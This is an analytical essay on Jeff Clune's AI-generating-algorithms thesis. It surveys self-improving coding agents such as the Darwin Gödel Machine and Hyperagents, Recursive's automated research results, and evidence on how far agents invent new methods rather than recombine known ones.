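The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real AI system. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test, and kept an archive of many versions instead of one program that keeps changing. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors.

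The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) improves coding agents by repeating a loop. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary program around the model that writes its prompts, gives it tools and controls how its answers are used. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of working offspring lowers it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
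2. A fixed procedure goes through the logs of the parent's attempts at coding tasks and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which makes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts coding tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves a tool for viewing and replacing particular lines, and a routine that tries several solutions and asks a language model to choose the best.

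The language model stayed the same during each run, so these gains came from the scaffold. The new scaffold also helped models that were not used in the search. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%.

However, the first agent was deliberately basic, which left easy gains to find. In October 2024 Anthropic had reported 49% on SWE-bench using the same version of Claude and a simple hand-built agent that ran commands and edited files by replacing text. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of tasks, but the DGM seems to have spent much of its two-week run reaching a level that engineers had already reached.

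Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the loop to see which ones mattered. When the first agent wrote every modification, instead of the improved agents, scores rose early and then levelled off. Without an archive, the system always modified its latest working version, and one bad change made every later improvement harder. The full DGM beat both versions on both benchmarks.

The test without an archive does not show that an archive beats keeping only the best agent so far, because a programmer without an archive would still go back to the best version. Two of the best agent's ancestors did score lower than their parents, and a search that kept only the best would have discarded them. But most agents attempted at most 60 tasks. At a success rate of 40%, a score from 60 tasks has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6/60}$, or about six percentage points, so a small drop could be due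 to chance.

### What Hyperagents adds

The DGM gets better at improving itself because its test tasks and its self-modification both involve programming. An agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at rewriting its own code. The procedure that proposes each new feature also never changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), again including Clune, set out to remove both restrictions.

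A hyperagent is a single editable program that contains a task agent, which does the task, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent's own code. Both start out simple. The task agent calls the language model once. The meta agent receives the location of the code, the results so far and the number of rounds left, and it may change anything in the program. The archive works as it does in the DGM.

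The new system improved about as much as the DGM on Polyglot, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and writing reward functions for simulated robots, where the original DGM struggled unless researchers customized it. Versions without self-improvement or without the archive made little or no progress.

In the most informative experiment, hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robot rewards were still effective at producing agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Nearly all of the benefit came from transferring the meta agent rather than the task agent. The meta agents had acquired a lasting memory and a way to track each version's performance, which help with almost any task. This is meta-learning at the level of the scaffold, because the outer loop found better ways of searching as well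 as better answers.

The underlying language model was frozen, as in the DGM. People also fixed the tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. The robot rewards are part of a training environment, but neither system has altered a neural network's architecture or the rule that trains its weights. The DGM's creators imagine agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but have left this for later work because training a language model takes so much computation.

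Other researchers have changed the search method but not what they are searching for. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all the agents descended from it, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a task.

### Recursive's results on training code

Recursive, which Clune co-founded, has applied agents to the code that trains models. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks whether the result came from cheating or luck, and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. The system runs many lines of research in parallel and combines the promising ones. In June 2026 the company reported three records.

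| Benchmark | Task | Best earlier result | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed up 235 kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors | 0.699, where 1 is the estimated limit | 0.754 |

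The speedrun gain is under 3%, though Amazon, Recursive's cloud provider, describes the old time as a two-year human record. The first result is more impressive because the rival solution came from several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive's improvement combined changes to the architecture, optimizer, attention, short-term memory and compiler settings, among others, so the system worked directly on Clune's first two pillars.

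Recursive also started the system from a plain Transformer with the AdamW optimizer. The error fell from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte, slightly lower than the community's best error. Recursive points out that the system may not have discovered those improvements independently, because its language models may already know many public techniques. The records show that the whole system works, but they can't show how much the search contributed, because the system was compared with other people's best solutions. A fairer test would give the same language models the same number of experiments in a plain loop that always edits the best recipe so far.

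### Automated research at the frontier laboratories

The DGM and Hyperagents use frozen models because only a few companies can afford to train new ones. At those companies, an improved model can help build its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

Much of this is ordinary engineering, but Anthropic also gives examples of research. With every release, it asks the new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The task is the same each time, so most of this progress presumably comes from better models.

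In another project, agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much each method narrowed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

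*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examines how much AI speeds up the company's progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative from the published version. METR also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

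A small public experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), supports the general direction. Participants had eight hours to speed up a training script with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight. Because the task was fixed, the difference came from the model and how people used it.

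Choosing experiments is a different skill from writing the code for them. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, separated the two by having the model under test, or a human expert, describe experiments in words while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each attempt at one of eight research problems could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor. The main measure compares the computation that the expert and the model need to reach the same score:

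$$\text{compute multiplier}=\frac{\text{computation the expert needs}}{\text{computation the model needs}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 against the best of at least two experts on each problem, so it would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The coding agent stayed the same, so nearly all of this increase came from better models.

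The problems suited automated research because each came with a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from Claude Opus 5.0 on four of them, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be chance, but METR found a similar pattern. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

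OpenAI's results are also mixed. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours but fail three quarters of complex coding tasks for running models. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development.

### Whether the agents invent anything

Agents can do well in these tests by applying methods that people have already published. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Designs AI*, measured how often they do. They chose six machine-learning tasks, such as identifying birds in photographs and forecasting the weather, and collected 327 human entries for them. From these they worked out which modules the methods for each task consist of, and which options people had used for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

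$$d(m_1,m_2)=\sum_{v}\mathbb{I}\big[x_v(m_1)\neq x_v(m_2)\big]$$

Here $x_v(m)$ is the option that method $m$ uses for module $v$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is one if the options differ and zero if they match. Two bird classifiers that differ only in their loss function are at distance one.

Six agents tried each of six tasks with and without access to human-written papers, giving 72 combinations. Ten of these matched or beat the best human result, and eight of the ten were on one task, recognizing emotions in text. Nearly half of the agents' methods matched a human method exactly, and more than 70% differed from the nearest human method in at most one module.

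Yang and colleagues also found that 96.8% of the agents' methods fell inside the space of human designs. It is easy to read too much into this figure, because a method with a completely new option for an existing module still counted as inside. The space was also built to fit the human methods, so there is no comparable figure for how often a new human method would fall outside it.

*TasteVal* does compare the models with human experts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model sort 540 of the models' solutions into four classes: tuned (a known recipe with new settings), composed (a new combination of known parts), modified (a known part with a changed structure) and invented (a new part). None was invented, and most solutions that did at least half as well as the expert were composed. The human experts invented nothing either. Their solutions were 20% tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. A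 few days of work on a well-defined problem may give too little reason to invent anything.

Agents also often avoid the part of the work that matters most to Clune's second pillar. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. The researchers then ran the changed code from scratch for up to 12 hours. For a result $x$ better than that of the original code, the score was

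$$0.1+0.9\times\frac{\varphi(x)-\varphi_b}{\varphi^{*}-\varphi_b}$$

where $\varphi$ converts each project's own measure to a common form, $\varphi_b$ is the original code's result and $\varphi^{*}$ is a perfect one. In one project, which removes weights from a language model, a change that cut the prediction loss from 3.98 to 2.79 closed 30% of the distance to zero and so scored about 0.37.

The average score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts made the result worse. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted things like settings, training time or model capacity but not how the model learns. These averaged 0.126, and the 122 that did change how the model learns averaged 0.226. Agents with the most thinking time changed how the model learns in 64% of their submissions, compared with 8% for those with the least, which suggests that many agents could work on the learning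 algorithm but did not try.

There is less room for improvement than these low averages suggest, because no language model can predict real text perfectly, so people can't reach a loss of zero either. But the finding about what agents change does not depend on the scale.

Longer runs have not produced new methods either. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described 153 runs in which 18 models tried to improve an optimizer so that a small language model would reach a set loss in as few training steps as possible. The runs lasted up to eight or nine days, without internet access. The starting recipe took 3,290 steps and the best human recipe took 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, but every winning ingredient resembled something in the literature. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new methods was a limit of the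 models or a result of the task.

Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through sudden insight. Ideas like the Transformer appear years apart, and most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, agents that only recombine known parts could still speed up AI research a great deal. That speedup would not make them AI-GAs, however, because people could still be supplying the ideas.

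### Whether the gain comes from the search or the model

Clune's thesis gives an important role to the search itself, especially to open-ended algorithms that keep an archive of stepping stones. If a good language model gets the same results with a much simpler search, its success provides little support for those algorithms.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves programs from an archive, with two simple methods. The first asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second shows the model a random selection of its earlier working programs before asking for more. On nine mathematical problems, with $20 for each method, the first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the second did so on six. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the exact counts could easily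 change if it were run again.

How people set up a problem mattered more than the search. On one problem, earlier evolutionary search had improved the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521 (lower is better). After Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482. None of the methods would have changed the formulation, which fits Joel Lehman's remark that DiscoRL depended on people designing a good space of rules.

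They also found that automated searches for scaffolds tended to pick designs that had scored well by chance in noisy tests. On competition mathematics, these scaffolds did worse than asking a model several times and taking the most common answer. The DGM is less prone to this problem because its best agents were tested on 200 tasks and also did better on a benchmark not used in the search.

Sampling alone is not always enough. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, gave each method 600,000 tokens per problem on 40 programming-contest problems. Repeatedly revising a program in response to test results scored 133 points more than independent sampling, and 158 more than their version of ShinkaEvolve. Examples from ShinkaEvolve's archive filled almost half of each prompt, so it could test only 27 programs per problem, compared with 54 for the revising method, and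 it gained less from each one.

These results are evidence against archives only in short searches with a fixed goal. Archives may still help over thousands of generations, when an odd early design has more time to lead to a better one. POET needed transfers between its courses to solve the hardest ones. But no test has yet shown a comparable benefit for an agent built on a language model when the simpler search could also return to its best solution.

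Prime Intellect's runs allow a rough comparison between models and scaffolds. The table gives the best result after 24 hours.

| Language model | Scaffold | Steps needed | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 3,010 | 41% |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 3,045 | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 3,120 | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 3,205 | 12% |
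| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 22% |

Switching models under the same scaffold changed the result by up to 195 steps, whereas switching Kimi K3's scaffold changed it by ten. Two runs with the same model and scaffold typically end about 54 steps apart, so the ten-step difference may be chance. The DGM's large gains from a better scaffold probably depended on how bare its first scaffold was. For research agents in 2026, the evidence mostly suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold.

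### An AI-GA or the manual path without the people

Clune did not specify how an AI-GA must search, so an agent that works like a human researcher can still qualify. If agents found the architecture, the learning algorithm and the environments for general AI with almost no human design, they would be an AI-GA, even if their outer loop resembled the work of a research laboratory.

A language model, however, starts with human designs learned from its training text. An agent that looks for the best way to combine attention and Muon, for example, automates the second phase of the manual path, but people designed the parts it combines.

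A system is an AI-GA to the extent that its own search supplies the parts and chooses the goals, and its results improve the process that makes the next version. It automates the manual path to the extent that its agents use parts discovered by people to pursue goals set by people. The number of people at work does not matter, so a laboratory could run for a month without anyone present and still follow the manual path.

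| System | What it changes | Where the parts come from | Who sets the goal | Whether the product helps design the next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | A coding agent's scaffold | Mostly familiar programming tools and routines | People, through benchmarks | Yes, automatically |
| Hyperagents | The scaffold and the procedure for rewriting it | A language model's proposals, kept if they work | People, through benchmarks | Yes, automatically |
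| Recursive's system | Architecture, optimizer and other training code | New combinations, probably with many known parts | People, through benchmarks | No, the trained models are too small |
| Agents at Anthropic | Code and experiments behind new models | People and agents together | Mostly people | Yes, with people directing the work |

By this definition, all four are closer to an automated manual path than to an AI-generating algorithm, though Hyperagents has moved furthest from the manual path. The DGM and Hyperagents build on their own improvements in each round, but they cannot change the language model they rely on for most of their reasoning. Anthropic's process changes the model, but people choose the direction. DiscoRL best meets the test of origin because it started from a random learning rule, although people chose its games and reward.

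This requirement is arguably too strict for machines, since human researchers also build on parts that others found, and Clune expected people to supply an AI-GA with starting materials such as neural networks. But whether a system counts as an AI-GA is a matter of degree. A laboratory that begins as an automated manual path could gradually become an AI-GA if its agents keep adding parts of their own.

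Agents are now good at combining parts, the phase of the manual path that Clune found so daunting. This confirms his expectation that machines would take over design, but it also weakens one of his reasons for thinking that the manual path would be slow. If general AI came from agents that combined human inventions, the manual path would have reached it first, with the help of automation, contrary to what he expected.

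An experiment could help to show whether agents discover the parts of AI systems or remember them from their training text. Researchers could train a language model only on text written before 2014, when attention entered machine translation, and ask agents built on it to improve a translation system. Failure would prove little, because a model trained on so little text about modern programming might be a poor engineer. But if the agents arrived at attention or something equally good, they would have discovered a major part themselves.

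## The argument that pretrained models are a shortcut to AI-generating algorithms

Most of the recent progress on Clune's three pillars has relied on pretrained models. Defenders of the thesis can argue that language models give AI-GAs a head start and that the models' success is not evidence against AI-GAs. In March 2023 Clune said that GPT alone would not be enough, but that GPT inside an AI-GA might let AI-GAs reach their goal decades sooner.

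Written out in full, this shortcut reply runs as follows:

1. Pretrained models alone will stop short of general AI.
2. Learned architectures, learned learning algorithms and generated environments will supply what is missing.
3. Pretrained models make all three much cheaper to develop.
4. So the success of pretrained models brings AI-GAs nearer.

The conclusion follows from the saving in resources alone, because a method that requires fewer resources arrives sooner whether or not anyone needs it. The other two premises explain why anyone would still want an AI-GA, which might otherwise arrive early but have no use.

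Clune's company, Recursive, went further when it announced itself in May 2026, writing that self-improving AI, driven by open-ended algorithms, is "the fastest path to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. It cited evolution and the decline of hand-designed methods, as the 2019 essay had, and added that human science is also an open-ended process. In *What happens when AI starts building itself?* (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, described the aim as automating research from the first idea to the final test, starting with research on AI.

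The people who make this argument benefit if others believe it. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, investors valued Recursive at $4.65 billion before it had published any technical results. In July, Amazon announced a $410 million collaboration between Recursive and its cloud business. The commercial interest does not make the claim false, and Clune argued for AI-GAs years before he had a company to finance, but the size of the investment is not evidence for the claim either. The same is true of Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers left Google to found in August 2026 to pursue a very similar idea.

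### Which models would stop short

Hardly anyone proposes to reach general AI by pretraining alone, so the claim that this would fail is easy to accept but does little to support AI-GAs. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, written by one of the company's lead investors, grants that pretraining has produced massive capabilities but says that "true reasoning and scientific discovery" need something to complement it. The leading developers already complement it with reinforcement learning, tools and agents that people mostly designed. The argument therefore leaves a role for AI-GAs only if those systems will also fall short of general AI.

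There is less reason to believe this than there was in 2023. Clune argued then that a model can't learn from people what people don't know. The systems behind the mathematical proofs of 2026 probably got past this limit with reinforcement learning and long thinking, and no developer has reported using anything like an AI-GA for them. It would be odd to say that a system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture lacks true reasoning. The ability to do experimental science is more plausibly missing, but an agent that plans experiments and learns from the results could be a conventional language model with access to a laboratory.

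The goal has also changed. Clune's 2019 forecast was about which path would reach general AI first, whereas Recursive's claim is about superintelligence. If conventional models reached general AI in 2030 but an open-ended system was the first to go far beyond it, Recursive would be right even though the 2019 forecast was wrong.

### What the pillars would supply

Language models do not keep what they learn from a prompt, and they depend on people for goals and for much of their training. In theory, the second and third pillars directly address these gaps. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, doubts that the gaps will close soon. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is still too poor at judging its own results. An open-ended algorithm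 that can't distinguish good changes from bad ones may stop after one round.

Clune's scheme includes verification in the third pillar, because his essay counts the reward function that defines success as part of a learning environment. But this doesn't explain how to produce a reliable test of success. Automatic tests are least reliable in fields other than code, mathematics and games, and a company that wants to automate all of science would need them most in those other fields.

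Clune is more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions exist for every obstacle and only need refining, and that self-improving AI is about where image generation was a decade ago, shortly before the pictures became much more realistic. The comparison is weak because he chose a technology that did improve quickly. Anyone can also see at a glance whether a generated face looks right, whereas it may take weeks of training to find out whether a new learning algorithm is any good. Even he gives self-improving AI only about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five.

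### How much cheaper the pillars have become

The best-supported part of the argument is that pretrained models reduce the amount of searching needed. The evolutionary search behind the Lion optimizer tested 30,000 programs in one run, while searches led by a language model typically test tens. Language models can also write rules for training language models. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI and researchers at Oxford and Cambridge used one to write loss functions for learning from human preferences. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* describes the best of these, DiscoPOP, as discovered and written entirely by the model.

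A pretrained model can shorten a search by proposing better candidates. If each candidate has a chance $p$ of being a useful improvement, the search needs $1/p$ candidates on average to find one. Random changes to a program mostly break it, so $p$ might be one in 30,000. A language model writes code that usually runs, and it tends to propose the kinds of changes that have helped before. If that raises $p$ to one in 30, the search needs a thousandth as many candidates.

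A pretrained model may do no better than chance at finding an idea unlike anything in its training text, and it may do worse if it keeps proposing familiar ones. DiscoPOP blends two loss functions that people already used, and most of what research agents have found since is similarly familiar. So pretrained models do shorten the search for the next improvement of a known kind, but nobody has shown that they do the same for the unfamiliar parts that an AI-GA might need to discover.

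### Whether Clune revised the thesis after the fact

A critic may object to the whole argument because Clune added pretraining to his pillars only after GPT-3 had succeeded, and a thesis revised to include whatever works can't be proved wrong. In 2019 Clune described an algorithm that "bootstraps itself up from scratch" and whose learning would not be "constrained by human priors", but four years later his version began with a model trained on human text.

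Clune answers much of this charge in the essay itself. He writes that AI-GAs are "not free of building blocks", lets the environment generator use the internet, and expects hybrids of the two paths. He also suggests imitating what people and animals do in YouTube videos as one task for a learner, and his team did much the same in Minecraft three years later. It would therefore be unfair to say that he ruled out human data and then changed his mind.

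The objection remains valid only as a criticism of emphasis. The 2019 essay discussed human data in a single paragraph near the end, as an optional aid to one pillar. By 2023 human data had become a pillar of its own, expected to speed up all the others. A research programme based on the essay would have put most of its money into simulated worlds and missed the most productive source of progress of the following years.

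The description of the thesis has widened in other ways too. The essay described a historical trend of "learned" solutions replacing hand-designed ones. In Recursive's version, "AI-driven processes" replace them, which fits a language model editing training code much better. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, now treats "self-improving AI" as another name for AI-generating algorithms, but a system can be one without being the other. Evolution, his model for an AI-GA, produced brains that played no part in designing it. Conversely, a system can improve itself by recombining parts that people invented, as present research agents mostly do. A research programme can reasonably broaden its aims like this, but if a self-improving language model succeeds, the 2019 thesis deserves credit only to the extent that the system learned its own architecture, learning algorithm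 and environments.

### If the method works but loses the race

Suppose a language model designed mostly by people becomes the first general AI and then builds a successful AI-GA. Every step of the shortcut argument would be true and Clune's research programme would survive, but his forecast that AI-GAs would reach general AI first would be false. Clune allowed for this in 2019, when he called it an open question whether there would be enough computing power for the third pillar before the manual path succeeded.

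A defender might say that the AI-GA should get the credit because the language model was only one of its components. That argument works if the larger system reaches general AI while the model on its own still falls short, but not if the model was already general AI when the search began.

The shortcut reply says nothing about which of these will happen, because pretrained models help both paths. Let $t_M$ and $t_A$ be the years that the manual path and the AI-GA path would still need if AI gave no help with the research, and let $s_M$ and $s_A$ be the factors by which that help speeds them up. AI-GAs come first only if

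$$\frac{t_A}{s_A}<\frac{t_M}{s_M},\qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{s_A}{s_M}>\frac{t_A}{t_M}$$

If AI-GAs were 20 years away and the manual path 10, tripling the speed of both would cut those times to about 6.7 and 3.3 years, and the manual path would still finish first. AI-GAs would finish first only if pretrained models sped them up more than twice as much as the manual path.

AI-GAs might advance faster than the manual path because they need fewer human decisions, so their progress depends less on how fast people can read results and hold meetings. But the companies on the manual path currently have the strongest models and much more computing power, and they use both in their own research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that each Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2023, and that OpenAI's president described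 a similar share of AI-written code at his company. These reports show how thoroughly both companies have adopted AI coding tools, though lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Recursive, by contrast, had just over 25 people when it launched.

### Defects that successors might inherit

A pretrained model may also pass on its faults. If it supplies the starting weights for its successors, writes their code and judges which ideas are interesting, a flaw in how it represents the world could persist through many generations. Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley (2025) proposed in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training produces such a flaw.

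Kumar and colleagues call this fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network stores one idea in several disconnected pieces, for instance with separate machinery for adding up pencils and chickens. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, for example if changing someone's hair colour in a picture also changes the trees behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each idea once and keeps unrelated ideas apart. Kumar and colleagues compare the first kind to software full of copied and pasted code, and the second to software that defines each function once.

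Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures much as people breed dogs. A very small neural network drew each picture by computing the hue, saturation and brightness of every pixel from its position:

$$(h,s,v)=f(x,y,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$$

Visitors to the site saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the ones they liked, and the site then showed them mutated offspring of those. They had no common target, yet they found thousands of recognisable images, including a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network to a standard layered form, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it by gradient descent to copy the picture. The copy looked the same as the original.

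The two networks were very different inside. Every neuron has a value at every pixel, so the researchers could draw each neuron as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and the later ones built on it. This is easy to achieve because a neuron that computes $e^{-x^2}$ gives the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so anything that depends on $x$ only through that neuron is symmetric. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture matched only in the final layer. When the researchers changed single weights, some in the bred network widened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changing any weight in the trained network just distorted the picture.

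If language models have the same flaw, they would be a poor starting point for an open-ended search, which needs small changes to lead to new things that still make sense. But an AI-GA might not avoid the flaw by starting from scratch. When earlier researchers had Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm copy a fixed picture, with no people choosing along the way, it produced networks more bloated than the originals. This suggests that the good representations came from people following what interested them rather than from evolutionary search itself. An automated system would need a substitute for their taste, and OMNI uses a language model, which may have the same flaw.

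Kumar and colleagues extend their result to language models only tentatively. The skull network had one picture to learn, whereas a language model is trained on arithmetic in an enormous number of settings, which may push it towards a single method. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three trials out of three but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, either because it had unified its methods of adding or because it had learned enough separate ones to cover the common cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. In spring 2025 GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with one extra thumb but not an ape's, which looks like fracture in a newer model. Architecture adds to the uncertainty, since dividing a model into expert sub-networks might keep ideas apart or might force several experts to learn the same idea.

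Evidence from inside language models is mixed. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures whether disturbing a model's ability to use a fact in one kind of task, such as multiple choice, also disturbs it in others. For facts about the languages of different countries, the average score was between 0.15 and 0.18, where higher numbers mean more sharing between tasks. Fracture would produce low scores like these. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job. That is evidence against entanglement, but it is weak evidence about fracture, since a network could contain five such neurons that all do the same job.

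Language models' mathematical results in 2026 are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Kumar and colleagues expected the damage to be worst at the frontiers of knowledge, where there is little training data. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Stanley said he would bet that language models have the flaw, though he wanted more evidence. He cited as a possible sign that models were winning mathematical competitions without producing new mathematics. They have since produced a great deal of it. Their representations may still be disorganized in a way that large amounts of computation can overcome, but the flaw has not stopped them from producing new mathematics, where its effects should have been most obvious.

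This problem may also be fixable. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) studied networks that continue to learn. In their simplest test, they took networks that compute $y=|x|$ and trained them alternately on that slope and a different one, using only positive values of $x$. When a network used a single weight for both slopes, its two halves changed together, while an ordinary trained network gradually forgot the negative half. The bred picture networks also forgot less than their trained copies. Rewarding a network for symmetry while it first learned an image of a butterfly cut its later forgetting by 47%, and rewarding the wrong symmetry increased forgetting. Lehman and Stanley say that none of this is ready for a frontier model.

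Their reward worked because they knew in advance that butterflies are symmetric. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to do without such knowledge by training a second network, the organizer, to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first. The main network then minimizes roughly

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

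so it pays a price for activity that has no simple pattern. On division with remainders modulo 97, a small Transformer usually took 98,000 training steps to solve problems it had not seen. With the best organizer it took 8,000. In another version, even an organizer with fixed random weights cut the number to 33,000, and a trained one cut it to 13,000, so part of the benefit comes from the constraint alone. The method adds computation and so far needs inputs of a fixed length.

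This weakens one argument for AI-GAs. If people can get cleaner representations from gradient descent by adding a term to the loss, they can fix the flaw on the manual path, without open-ended search, and the models that AI-GAs build on would improve too. Supporters of the thesis can still point to the organizer, a loss that the system partly learns for itself.

### Byrnes's case for designing the learning algorithm directly

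The shortcut reply also assumes that people will want to search for a learning algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, as they have written nearly all existing ones. In his analogy, a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to a training run, and the engineers who designed the algorithm take the place of evolution. An outer loop would still help tune settings, but it would not have to invent the algorithm.

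Computing time is one reason to agree with him. If testing one candidate takes a month on a large cluster, a search through 1,000 takes more than 80 years on that cluster. An engineer who understands why a candidate failed can rule out hundreds of similar ones without running them.

The history of language models mostly supports Byrnes. In-context learning is the exception, but developers still rely on hand-written rules for every lasting change to a model, and Byrnes's argument is mainly about learning that lasts.

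In 2023 Clune said that a full GPT run for every candidate would be too expensive for any search. He said an automated system should instead work as researchers do, experimenting with small models, testing the promising designs on larger ones, checking how performance changes with size, and launching only a few full-scale runs. So far the published searches have tested only the early steps of this plan.

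A language-model agent that reads the results of an experiment, works out why a learning rule failed and writes a better one is running an outer loop, but it does so with the kind of understanding that Byrnes attributes to engineers. If such agents invent the algorithm for general AI, he will have been right that the invention takes understanding, but wrong that humans would do it. His objection is therefore much stronger against blind search than against a search led by a pretrained model. However, this defence makes the search start to look like the manual path with machines in place of the engineers.

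### Removing the model or removing the search

One way to test the shortcut reply is to ask what would happen to a result if researchers took away the pretrained model, and what would happen if they kept the model and took away the search. Let $R(m,s)$ be the result, where $m$ is one if the system includes a pretrained model and zero otherwise, and $s$ does the same for the search. The reply needs both of these differences to be large:

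$$R(1,1)-R(0,1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R(1,1)-R(1,0)$$

The difference on the left is how much the model adds to a system that already searches. If it is near zero, the model is not a shortcut. The difference on the right is how much the search adds to a system that already has the model. If it is near zero, the system's performance comes from the language model and can't be credited to an AI-GA.

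| Result | Without the pretrained model | Without the search |
|---|---|---|
| POET solves hard obstacle courses | No change, since it uses none | Agents stop in front of the obstacles |
| DiscoRL finds new learning rules | No change, since it starts from random weights | The rule stays random and useless |
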